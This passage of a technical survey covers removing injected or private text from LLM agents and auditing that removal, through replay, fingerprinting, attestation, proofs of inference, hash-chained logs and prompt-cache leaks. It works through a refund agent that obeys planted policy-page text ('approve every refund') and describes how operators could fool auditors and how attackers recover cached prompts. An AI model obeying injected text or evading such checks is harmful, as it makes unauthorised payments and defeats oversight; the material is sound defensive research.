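| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory cleaned only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights changed only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Changing the weights produced most of the improvement, but doing both worked best. In a separate test of a running agent, retrieval of a deleted entry fell from 100% to 0%.

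The only firm guarantees are that search returns no blocked entry if it consults the blocklist, and that the software marks dependent notes as outdated or lowers the count of entries that support them. Everything else depends on the measured attack scores. Wang and colleagues compare SBU with a memory rebuilt from the retained entries alone, which is close to the never-arrived standard for memory. But SBU's figures in that comparison are labelled as coming from a test with 100 deletions and are the same as those from a test with 1,000, so they can't show that SBU matches the rebuilt memory.

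SBU's target also differs from an agent that never saw the data. SBU trains the model to be uncertain, but a model that never stored an exam question might still answer it from general knowledge. *Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its method deletes entries from an agent's memory and adds a prompt that steers the agent's behaviour, with the stated goal of matching an agent that never had the information. But for a car that must forget a private address, the paper also requires zero probability of ever going there, even though a car that had never learned the address might drive past it by chance.

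Both methods depend on finding the affected notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says that such a recovery produces a report on the discovered descendants, "not a global forgetting guarantee".

### Noninterference

Computer scientists had a precise way to say that one party has no effect on another long before language models. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a machine that receives commands from users. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, each labelled with its user, and let $w_u$ be what user $u$ sees afterwards. Let $P_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from a group $G$ deleted. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if

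$$[[w]]_u=[[P_G(w)]]_u$$

for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$.

In the refund case, $G$ contains the attacker, whose command is the edit to the policy page, and $u$ is the customer. Deleting the edit gives the history that the never-arrived standard uses. The customer sees "keep it" in one history and a refusal in the other, so the attacker has interfered.

A removal requirement can take the same form. If $r$ is the operator's command to remove the planted text, then everything the customer sees after $r$ should satisfy $w\,r_u=P_G(w)_u$. This allows interference before the removal but not after.

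Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, shows how to prove noninterference without examining every sequence. Three conditions on single steps are enough:

- States that look alike to a user give that user the same output.
- Such states still look alike after the same command.
- A command from someone who must not interfere leaves the state looking unchanged to the user.

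The refund agent violates the last condition when it reads the planted text. A complete rollback lasts because of the middle condition. If the restored state equals the clean one and both runs then receive the same inputs and random draws, their states stay equal at every later step.

Noninterference is hard for a working agent to satisfy because it has to hold for every edit the attacker could make. An agent that can't distinguish the attacker's sentences from the shop's can guarantee noninterference only by ignoring the page, which would also prevent it from learning the refund period.

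The original definition also assumes a machine without randomness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that a probabilistic version holds for agent programs written in a small formal language. Its guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

### Deletion compliance

Garg and colleagues build randomness and outside parties into their definition from the start. It has three participants: a data collector $X$, a requester $Y$ who sends data and later asks for its deletion, and an environment $Z$ that stands for everyone else. In the real run, $Y$ sends the data and requests deletion. In the ideal run, $Y$ stays silent. Any test $D$ may then inspect the collector's memory, $\mathrm{state}_X$, and everything the environment has seen, $\mathrm{view}_Z$, and output 0 or 1. The collector complies if

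$$\big|\Pr[D(\mathrm{state}_X^{\text{real}},\mathrm{view}_Z^{\text{real}})=1]-\Pr[D(\mathrm{state}_X^{\text{ideal}},\mathrm{view}_Z^{\text{ideal}})=1]\big|\le\varepsilon(\lambda)$$

where $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible as the security parameter $\lambda$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, compliance is perfect.

For the refund agent, $X$ is the agent with its memory and software, $Y$ is the source of the planted sentences, and $Z$ includes the customer and the bank. If the operator catches the sentences before the agent sends anything, a full rollback can satisfy the definition, because the rerun draws from the same distribution as a clean run. Once the customer has read "keep it", that reply is part of $\mathrm{view}_Z$, and repairing the agent cannot remove it.

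Garg and colleagues offer a weaker, conditional version for collectors that pass data on. It assumes that the outside parties also delete properly, and it compares their final memory instead of everything they have seen. This suits an agent that keeps its notes with a storage company that honours deletion requests, but not one that deals with a customer who remembers the reply or a bank that keeps permanent records.

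Under the definition, the collector isn't responsible for dependencies it can't know about. In one example, a user sends a name, receives a scrambled version of it, and stores that version as a separate item. If the user then asks for only the name to be deleted, the collector does not have to recognise that the other item is a version of it. For the same reason, an agent's operator would not have to find a secret that a customer copied from one chat and pasted into another without saying so.

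Some results derived from removed content can stay. Garg and colleagues show that a data collector need not update the output of a differentially private calculation after a deletion. The output distribution of such a calculation barely changes when a small part of its input changes. For example, a shop could keep a suitably noisy average of thousands of customer ratings after deleting one. The refund agent's plan does not qualify, because two sentences reversed it.

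### Keeping untrusted text away from the deciding model

Another approach is to keep the text from the model that makes the plan. CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A policy checks these labels before allowing or denying each tool call.

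For the refund, the program might look up the delivery date, fetch the policy page, use the quarantined model to extract the number of days the policy allows, and pay only if the kettle arrived within that period. The planted sentences cannot remove the date check, because the privileged model wrote it before the program fetched the page. But if they cause the quarantined model to report a limit of 9,999 days, the unaltered program pays the refund. A security policy could prevent this by denying payments that depend on text from a web page, provided that the labels also track dependence through the program's if-statements. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the confidentiality guarantee of another system, FIDES, does not account for this kind of dependence.

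This design makes later removal easier. The plan is already clean, so the operator can keep it, discard the values that came from the page, and rerun the program from the point where it fetched that page. Payments and replies already sent are as hard to undo as before.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks on AgentDojo with "comparable task performance", and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as "comparatively modest". But a benchmark average can hide large losses on particular jobs. For example, if the request is "do whatever this email asks", the privileged model can't plan the task until something has read the email.

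Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers noninterference too strong for useful agents and proposes a weaker standard. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitoring, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. Under this standard, the refund agent may take a number of days from the policy page but may not obey an order there to skip the check.

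Dongol also gives a computer-checked proof that one rule achieves this whatever the plan. The rule permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Under this rule, the refund agent could not pay anyone after opening the policy page, even customers who are owed a refund, so a person or a separate program would have to make those payments.

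## How an outside auditor could check the claim

Suppose the refund agent's operator has removed the planted sentences, rebuilt the context and promised that nothing of them affects the agent's next reply. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence for three claims:

1. The recorded context is complete. It includes every message, tool result and memory note the model could draw on.
2. The stated model computed the reply from that record.
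3. No other state fed into the computation, such as old cache entries.

Evidence for the second claim doesn't establish the third, because a contaminated cache often gives the same tokens as a clean one.

### Exact replay

To replay the run exactly, the auditor needs the recorded text, the model's weights, the sampling settings, the random seed and a deterministic server with the same hardware and software. The auditor runs the model again and checks whether the new output matches the recorded output. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifiable inference, settles disputes this way. It warns that a difference of even one bit would make it impossible to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty.

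*AGNT2* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain on which agents buy services from one another, concludes that rerunning a model can't prove an output wrong. Its agents sample at a temperature above zero, so even a faithful rerun can produce different words. On a deterministic server, an auditor with the recorded seed can repeat the random draws and reproduce the output.

The operator shouldn't choose the seed, because they could try several and keep the result they prefer. This would distort the outcome in the same way as choosing among reruns, and the auditor's replay would reproduce the selected result without revealing the selection. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a model computed, derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies.

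A replay takes about as much computation as the original run but can take less time, because the auditor already has the reply and the model can process it in bulk. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast as writing the reply token by token. The replay's bits will match the original's only if the server has slicing invariance.

The operator can publish a hash of the cache so that the auditor can check the cache as well as the tokens. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. With Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for the refund agent's 900 tokens is about 118 MB, while its hash is 32 bytes. The auditor rebuilds the cache from the record and compares its hash with the published one.

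This test is strict enough to fail an honest operator whose GPUs or kernels differ from the auditor's. A dishonest operator could still pass by building a clean cache, publishing its hash and letting the agent continue with the contaminated one.

### Replay with a tolerance for rounding

On an ordinary server, the auditor has to decide whether a difference comes from rounding or from something worse. DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues described in November 2025, scores each recorded token against the choice of a trusted copy of the model. The auditor runs the copy over the recorded text to get a logit $\ell_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. As in SGLang's deterministic mode, the sampler adds noise $g_i$ from the shared seed to each logit and picks the highest total, which at temperature $T$ is $z_i=\ell_i+Tg_i$. The score of the recorded token $t^*$ is

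$$\min\Big(\max_i z_i-z_{t^*},\ \Delta_{\max}\Big)$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ limits the effect of rare extreme values. The score is 0 if the trusted copy picks the same token. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

For example, Hydari and Iqbal's support agent has logits of 2.5 for looking up the order and 1.35 for escalating. If the noise is 0.2 and 1.1, and $T=1$, the totals are 2.7 and 2.45, so a clean agent looks up the order. If residue has raised the logit for escalating by 1, the total for escalating becomes 3.45, and the contaminated agent escalates. The auditor, working from the clean text, gives the escalation a score of only 0.25, which could easily be due to rounding. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on a different type of GPU from the trusted copy, 1% of honest tokens scored above 0.61.

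One token is therefore weak evidence, and the method relies on averages. The table shows how well DiFR detected four faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The figures are AUCs computed only over thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
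|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

When the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, the auditor could detect even the temperature change from a few thousand tokens. But an honest provider's software can look faulty. A widely used Hugging Face program produced differences as large as those from an 8-bit cache, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs.

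A false-alarm rate of 1% is high if most operators are honest. Suppose 5 of 1,000 removals are faulty and the test catches all five. It also flags about 10 of the 995 sound removals, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test DiFR on a falsified context. They introduced faults in the model's arithmetic or sampling but did not change its input text. The closest evidence comes from their check of five companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their higher scores. The score therefore seems to respond to a changed context, but the check did not separate this effect from other differences.

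If the operator left the planted sentences out of the record, DiFR would probably detect the omission quickly, because a model that hadn't seen them would rarely begin a plan with "approve every refund". A faint trace in the cache would be much harder to detect. If it disturbed the logits about as much as storing the cache in 8 bits does, the auditor would need thousands of tokens to detect it, and the refund agent wrote only 80.

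An auditor needs far fewer tokens when comparing fingerprints of the model's internal numbers. In Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider multiplies each token's hidden state $a$ by a random matrix $P$ and saves the result, a much shorter list $f=Pa$. The auditor does the same with a trusted copy of the model and measures the distance between the two lists. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 tokens were enough to detect an 8-bit cache almost perfectly at a 1% false-alarm rate.

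*TOPLOC*, an earlier fingerprinting method, was tested on altered prompts. It reports detecting every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, using 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold misses small deviations such as quantisation.

Fingerprints are weak evidence of a removal because they show that the model would produce certain internal numbers when reading a text, but not that it produced them while writing it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write anything, run the model over it and send matching fingerprints. The refund operator could likewise get perfect fingerprints by running a fresh model over the clean transcript, while the live agent kept using its contaminated cache.

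*IMMACULATE* (2026) handles rounding differently. An auditor sends random requests that look like any other customer's, then requires the provider to prove how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model. The auditor can detect cheating from these distances only over a large number of requests. The method therefore suits checking whether a provider routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it is a poor fit for detecting one removal in one session.

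### Hardware attestation

An auditor can prevent the two-cache trick by checking which program is running. Some processors have a protected mode in which the chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer vouches for. The auditor compares this hash with the hash of a program they have read. If that program also reports hashes of its inputs, outputs and the live cache, the auditor knows which cache the agent was using.

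Attestation needs no second run and no access to the weights, but it requires suitable hardware. In *FlashProve-Next*, which presents another system for proving inference, Song (2026) objects that the auditor must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. Song adds that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Attestation can't show that the program removes text correctly. A chip running fak's cut-and-re-rotate eviction would produce a valid attestation even though that removal is inexact. The auditor has to read the code, including the parts that handle caching and memory, and confirm that removed text can't reach the model by another path.

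### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check a computation without repeating it. The operator publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each reply, the operator computes a proof that the committed model produces that reply from the stated input. The auditor needs the commitment, the proof and a checking program. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved, so it can hide the weights. It can also hide the context if the statement refers to it only through a commitment.

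Until recently, proofs took too long for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 23 days of preparation and then about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the same system on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Solberg's Sable proves every generated token and where the reply stops. At a positive temperature, it also proves the random draws.

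| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 seconds for 16,384 | Not after about 19,000 proofs |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7B parameters, 16B used per token) | About 9 seconds per window of 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. A 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof is 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

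By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the greedy choice after a window of text. The refund agent's 900 tokens fit into one window. Proving a 24-token reply, with one proof per token, would fill one batch and take just under four minutes. Neither system, as tested, could handle the earlier coding agent's 32,000 tokens. FlashProve's windows are too short, and Sable ran out of GPU memory on a sequence of about that length.

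These systems prove statements about whole numbers, so they replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. The proof applies to the agent only if the operator serves this integer model, which is less accurate than the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original and picks the same greedy token at 86.3% of positions. Integer arithmetic removes the rounding problem because every step has one correct result, so an auditor with the weights could also replay the model exactly on any hardware.

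Spot-checking reduces the work and can be done on the floating-point model as it is. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few sampled parts, which the client checks in 12 milliseconds. Song's FlashProve-Next also checks random samples and allows for rounding within each one. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with probability $2^{-105}$, so an operator who makes $2^{64}$ attempts succeeds with probability at most $2^{-41}$.

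That guarantee has a threshold, which Song sets at one half by default, so a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass. For the refund agent's 80 tokens, that means 39 replacements, more than enough to approve a refund. Lowering the threshold to 10% still allows seven and makes proving take about 6.6 times as long. Spot-checking therefore works well against a provider who runs a cheaper model to save money, but it can miss the few words that make a removal fail.

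Like an exact replay of the tokens, a full proof shows the auditor that the reply is what the model gives for that context, but it doesn't require handing over the weights. To cover a removal, it would also have to prove that the new context is the old one with $e$ cut out.

Song's design comes closest to covering the other two claims. Its statement includes hidden prompts, injected text and hidden reasoning, and it links the turns of a session so that each reply must start from the state the previous one left. It doesn't cover whether a tool's output is genuine. Song has so far reported complete proofs only for much smaller models, including one for Qwen3-0.6B that took 450 seconds. It has not yet been proved that this version reveals nothing.

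### Comparing a cleaned agent with a clean one

An auditor without access to the weights, the cache or the code can still put the same questions to the repaired agent and to a clean agent that never read the removed text, but someone has to supply the clean agent. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning that compare a model with a retrained one are generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical test that needs no retrained model. A clean agent is much easier to make than a retrained model, since prefilling $p\oplus s$ takes seconds.

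On a deterministic server with matched seeds, the auditor can compare the replies token by token. Suppose 3,000 independent trials show no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest rate that would still give such a result at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. By the same formula, the 450 matching draws that Yao and colleagues observed give a limit of about 0.7%, if the draws were independent. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million trials.

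The trials are independent only if each one starts from a fresh copy of the same saved state and the auditor draws each question at random. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions would provide much less evidence than 3,000 questions drawn at random. The limit applies only to questions like those the auditor asked. Even within that limit, an agent that serves a million customers could go wrong with up to 1,000 of them.

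An attacker can plant text that changes the agent's behavior only in rare cases, which makes the ordinary mismatch rate almost irrelevant. Suppose the text told the agent to refund any customer who mentions a certain four-character code of letters and digits. There are about 1.7 million such codes, so 3,000 random ones would have a 0.2% chance of including the right one. The two agents would match on every other question. With Dobre and colleagues' images, the conversation was similarly ordinary small talk until the user asked for a recommendation.

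Without matched seeds, even two clean agents give different replies, so the auditor has to compare distributions of replies. Karvonen and colleagues describe one such test that draws 100 reference replies for every prompt and still can't reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original. They also defeated a simpler statistical test by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until its average matched the original's. Such tests would probably also miss differences as small as those from leftover cache entries.

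The next table shows how each method applies to each of the three claims. The entries are inferences from how each method works, because none of the sources describes an audit of a removal.

| Method | Is the record complete? | Did the reply come from it? | Was there no other state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of tokens | Only gaps that changed a token show up | Yes | Only for the tokens compared |
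| Exact replay with a cache hash | As above | Yes | Yes, if the hash is of the live cache |
| Replay with a tolerance | Only gaps with a large effect show up | Approximately | Large traces only |
| Attestation | If the program records every input | If the program is correct | If the program is correct |
| Proof of inference | Only what the statement covers | Yes, for the model it proves | Only for the replies proved |
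| Black-box comparison | No | No | Only for questions like those asked |

### Why the final state is not enough

Thudi and colleagues show that even a training log can't prove that a developer left out a certain record. The log contains the current weights, the batch of data and the update rule for each training step. A verifier repeats the step and checks that the result matches the next set of weights, within a tolerance for hardware noise.

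The developer can forge such a log. Training moves the weights by the average of what each example in the batch calls for:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(x_i)$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla L(x_i)$ is the direction that example $x_i$ contributes. If a batch contains the unwanted record and its two examples contribute 2 and 4, a batch without the record whose examples contribute 1 and 5 gives the same average. The developer can write the second batch into the log, and every step will still pass. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only that the developer used a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection.

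Part of this argument fails for a context. A model's weights do not include its training text, but a context still contains its text, and the cache is computed from that text by a fixed calculation. An auditor can recompute the cache and compare it with the live one, without relying on any account of how the live cache was produced. On a deterministic server the two must match exactly, so a trace of removed content cannot pass as numerical noise. An auditor with access to the live cache can therefore confirm from the present state alone that the context meets the edited-text standard.

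The argument carries over to the agent's history, because an exact repair leaves no trace in the context. The operator can also forge the agent's own words, much like a batch, by keeping the contaminated reply and searching for a seed with which a clean agent would have written it. A one-word choice with a probability of 20% takes about five tries. An exact 50-token plan whose tokens each have a probability of one half would take about $10^{15}$ tries, but the operator needs only a plan with the same effect.

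A certificate that the removed content never reached the agent needs evidence of which saved state the operator restored, which inputs the agent then received, and who fixed the seed beforehand. A proof that the removal method is exact isn't enough, because it doesn't show that anyone used the method. For example, in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, the certificate for retraining from scratch contains only the trivial fact that retraining is exact.

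### Logs that an operator cannot quietly rewrite

The usual tool for recording a process is a hash-chained log. Let $r_i$ be the $i$th record, such as a customer's message, a tool result or a removal command. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},r_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. If the operator later changes record 3, then $h_3$ changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who holds the latest hash can detect the change by recomputing the chain.

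The operator could still rewrite the whole log and compute a new chain. To prevent this, somebody else has to receive the latest hash during the session. For example, the shop could send it to the customer with each reply or to a public timestamping service every minute. A signature with the operator's own key, as on fak's deletion certificates, doesn't help, because the operator can sign the new version too.

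A hash chain protects what is in the log, but it doesn't show that everything is there. If the agent reads a page and the software never records it, the chain is still valid. Nobody can rule this out from the log alone, but an auditor has several ways to make omissions harder:

- The other parties can keep their own records. If the bank numbers its payment orders and the log contains orders 1, 2 and 4, something is missing.
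- The operator can route every input through one recording program and have the hardware attest that the model accepts input only from there.
- The auditor can replay the recorded replies. If the log omits the planted sentences but includes the plan to approve the refund, a clean replay will probably produce a different plan.

Replay finds an omission only if the missing text changed something the agent wrote. If the agent read a customer's password and never used it, the replayed replies would match the originals even with the password left out. The auditor would then depend on the customer's records or on the attested recorder. Neither helps if the operator ran a second copy of the agent outside the system and passed on what that copy learned as an ordinary tool result.

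### When evidence of a deletion gives away the secret

To confirm that an operator removed the right passage, the auditor has to know what the passage was. A log that keeps the full text has not deleted it. If the log keeps only a hash, nobody can run the hash function backwards, but anyone with the hash can check guesses against it. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try in well under a second. A home address is not much safer, since lists of addresses are easy to obtain.

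A hash of the contaminated cache has the same weakness on a deterministic server. Someone who has the weights and the rest of the text can insert each possible PIN and compare the resulting hash with the original. At about 0.2 seconds per guess for a short context, trying all 10,000 takes roughly half an hour.

The standard remedy is a salt, a long random number that the operator hashes together with the text. Song's design uses one for each value it commits to. The log can then chain these salted fingerprints in place of the records themselves:

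$$c_i=H(\text{salt}_i,r_i),\qquad h_i=H(h_{i-1},c_i)$$

The operator can delete $r_i$ and its salt and keep $c_i$. The chain remains valid, and nobody can test guesses without the salt, but nobody can show what $c_i$ stood for either. If the operator keeps the salt, it can prove later which text was removed, but anyone who obtains the salt can recover a short secret by guessing.

While the removed text and the salt still exist, an auditor can check that the new context is the old one without $e$, sign a statement saying so, and watch the operator destroy both. Later readers have to trust the auditor, who has seen the removed text. A zero-knowledge proof of the same statement would not reveal the text to anyone new, and readers could still check it after the operator destroyed the salt. The log would still show that a record once stood at position $i$. Whether the operator may keep that information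 depends on the legal duties to retain or erase it.

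## What an audit must cover for injected instructions and for sensitive data

An injected instruction does harm through what the agent does after reading it, so an audit has to establish what the agent did between reading the text and its removal from the context, and whether the text still affects the agent's behaviour. A secret does harm when the wrong person gets a copy. Repairing the agent can't undo that disclosure, so the audit mainly has to establish who or what could have received the secret.

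After an injection, the operator should preserve the logs of everything the agent read and did, because they are the best evidence of what the injection caused. But if the agent read a secret, those logs contain extra copies of it, so the operator should delete most of the logs.

### A poisoned tool result found twenty steps later

Suppose the refund agent keeps working after it reads the planted sentences, and the scanner flags the page twenty steps later.

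| Step | What happens | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent fetches the policy page | The exact text it received and a list of other sessions that fetched the page |
| 6 | It plans to skip the date check | The state saved after step 4, for a clean rerun |
| 8 | It tells the customer to keep the kettle | The message as sent |
| 11 | It orders the refund | The bank's own record of the payment |
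| 14 | It saves a note: "approve every refund" | A list of every session that loaded the note |
| 17 | It tells a warehouse agent to expect no return | The warehouse agent's log from then on |
| 21 | In a new session, it loads the note and approves a second customer's refund | The full record of that session |
| 25 | The scanner flags the page | A copy of all logs from before any cleaning |

At step 25, the operator should first block the note and suspend payments, because other sessions could act on the note during the audit. The operator should then copy the logs before cleaning anything.

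The search also has to go back before step 5. The attacker may have changed the page days earlier, so other sessions could have read the altered page without any scanner flagging it. The shop can get the time of the change from its website's edit history.

The second customer may have been entitled to a refund, so some of what happened after step 5 may not be damage. The auditor can check this against the delivery date and the genuine policy without rerunning the agent. A rerun is more useful for decisions that no written rule covers.

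### A patient record pasted by mistake

Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's record into a chat with a clinic's scheduling agent and notices the mistake 20 minutes later. The agent reaches its model through a gateway, a service that forwards requests from many customers to model providers.

| Time | What happens | Where new copies may be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | The nurse pastes the record | Transcript, gateway logs, provider's cache and logs |
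| 09:01 | The agent searches the web for the patient's drug | Search company's logs |
| 09:03 | It saves a note with the diagnosis | Memory store and its search index |
| 09:05 | A debugging tool uploads a trace of the session | Tool vendor's servers |
| 09:20 | The operator deletes the record and rebuilds the context | No new copies, but the earlier ones outside the context remain |
| 3 March, 02:00 | A nightly backup runs | Backup of the memory store |
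| 20 March | A developer builds a training set from saved traces | Training file, then possibly a model's weights |

By 09:20 the agent's context may be bitwise identical to a clean one, but most copies of the data still exist elsewhere. Questioning the agent would reveal few of them, so the auditor has to trace the data, starting with every outgoing request after 09:00.

If the nurse had pasted a password, the clinic could change it within minutes and make every copy useless. The auditor would then check for unfamiliar logins between 09:00 and the change. A diagnosis can't be reset like a password, so the clinic has to find each copy and either delete it or find out when it will expire.

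### Where to look

| Place | For an injection | For a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Caches shared between sessions | Usually harmless to other sessions | Another customer may be able to confirm a guess |
| Saved caches in main memory or on disk | A resumed session could load contaminated entries | Each is a copy of the text |
| Provider logs | Useful evidence that may expire | Copies the operator often can't delete early |
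| Debugging traces | Often the best record of the agent's actions | Copies that may be with an outside vendor |
| Training sets built from transcripts | A model could learn the bad behaviour | A model could learn the secret |

Shared caches are usually harmless after an injection. Prefix caching reuses entries only when the prefix matches exactly, so any session that reuses contaminated entries has the injected text in its own transcript, where a search can find it. This doesn't hold for servers that reuse entries outside a matching prefix.

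Saved cache entries count as copies of the text. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone with the entries and the model's weights can recover the text one token at a time. The attacker runs the model on candidate tokens, starting with the most likely, and compares each resulting key with the stored one. The right token's key is much closer than the others. If an operator has used cut and shift to remove a short secret, an attacker could probably confirm guesses about it the same way, because later keys still depend on the removed text.

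Luo and colleagues point out that services usually store and move caches unencrypted for speed. Even services that run on protected hardware often keep the cache outside the protected area, so an attestation of the serving program would not cover the cache.

Search indexes need a separate check because they can lag behind the notes they cover. The memory system from Wang and colleagues, for example, rebuilds its index only after its blocklist passes 100 entries.

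### Leaks through shared prompt caches

A server usually responds faster when it already has the beginning of a prompt in its cache. If customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess and learn from the response time whether someone else recently sent the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers this way in September and October 2024. Each test compared response times for 250 prompts that should have matched cached text and 250 that could not. They detected caching at eight providers and caches shared among all customers at seven. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them, so these results no longer describe current services.

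Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed whole prompts in a laboratory test, reported in *I Know What You Asked*. SGLang's scheduler first served the waiting requests with the longest cached match, so a correct guess came back before the wrong ones. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Llama2-13B when the attacker had no background knowledge. When the attacker knew the prompt's template, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height.

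Luo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical on servers that cache text in blocks, often of 16 tokens, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 16-token block has $10^{80}$ possible contents. Free text is therefore hard to guess, but a patient record on a standard form can be much easier. An attacker who knows all the text up to the end of the block, except which of 500 diagnoses fills one gap, needs at most 500 guesses.

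Timing is also an unreliable test. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, model size, server load and hardware. An auditor can therefore conclude little from finding no timing difference on a busy server.

Many providers now report how many input tokens came from the cache, which gives a clearer signal than timing alone. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) used both timing and these counts to test OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. It found no cache sharing between accounts when customers used the three providers directly. When requests went through OpenRouter, a large gateway, on its default settings, Groq reported cached text from another account in every test, and Fireworks responded in an average of 0.386 seconds instead of 0.428. The evidence for OpenAI was weak, with matches in only 4.8% of requests. The sharing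 arose because OpenRouter sent customers' requests under its own account, and it disappeared when they supplied their own provider keys.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the token counts in a test with four requests. Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated text. If the cached-token counts are 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, Bob has read Alice's cache. Counts of 0, 0, 1,408 and 0 mean the cache worked but Bob couldn't reach it. If Alice's repeat returns no cached tokens, the test is inconclusive.

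All five gateway programs tested with a shared provider key leaked in this way, with both OpenAI and Anthropic as the provider. Tests on OpenRouter in August 2026 found sharing for 12 of 28 popular models. The researchers also recovered an eight-word test secret on one live service, though each word was one of only four possibilities.

The clinic's auditor can run the same test with random text instead of the patient's record, because sending the record would create a new cached copy. A positive result shows that another customer could have tested guesses on that route, but only the gateway's request logs might show whether anyone did. Separate caches for each organisation don't stop colleagues from testing guesses, which matters in a clinic where only some staff are allowed to read patient records.

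*Mirage* (2026) notes that giving every user a separate cache removes the leak between users but loses the savings from shared text. A compromise is to share only the public beginning of a prompt, such as an agent's standard instructions. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%.

### What the right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. It will rarely apply to an attacker's instruction, but the logs that keep the instruction may contain customers' personal data.

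The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection regulators. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the right applies on any of six grounds, including that the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose or that the organisation processed it unlawfully. Either ground could apply to the record in the scheduling agent. The right also has five exceptions, including legal duties to keep data and the defence of legal claims. The clinic might therefore have to delete the agent's copy while keeping the original in the patient's file.

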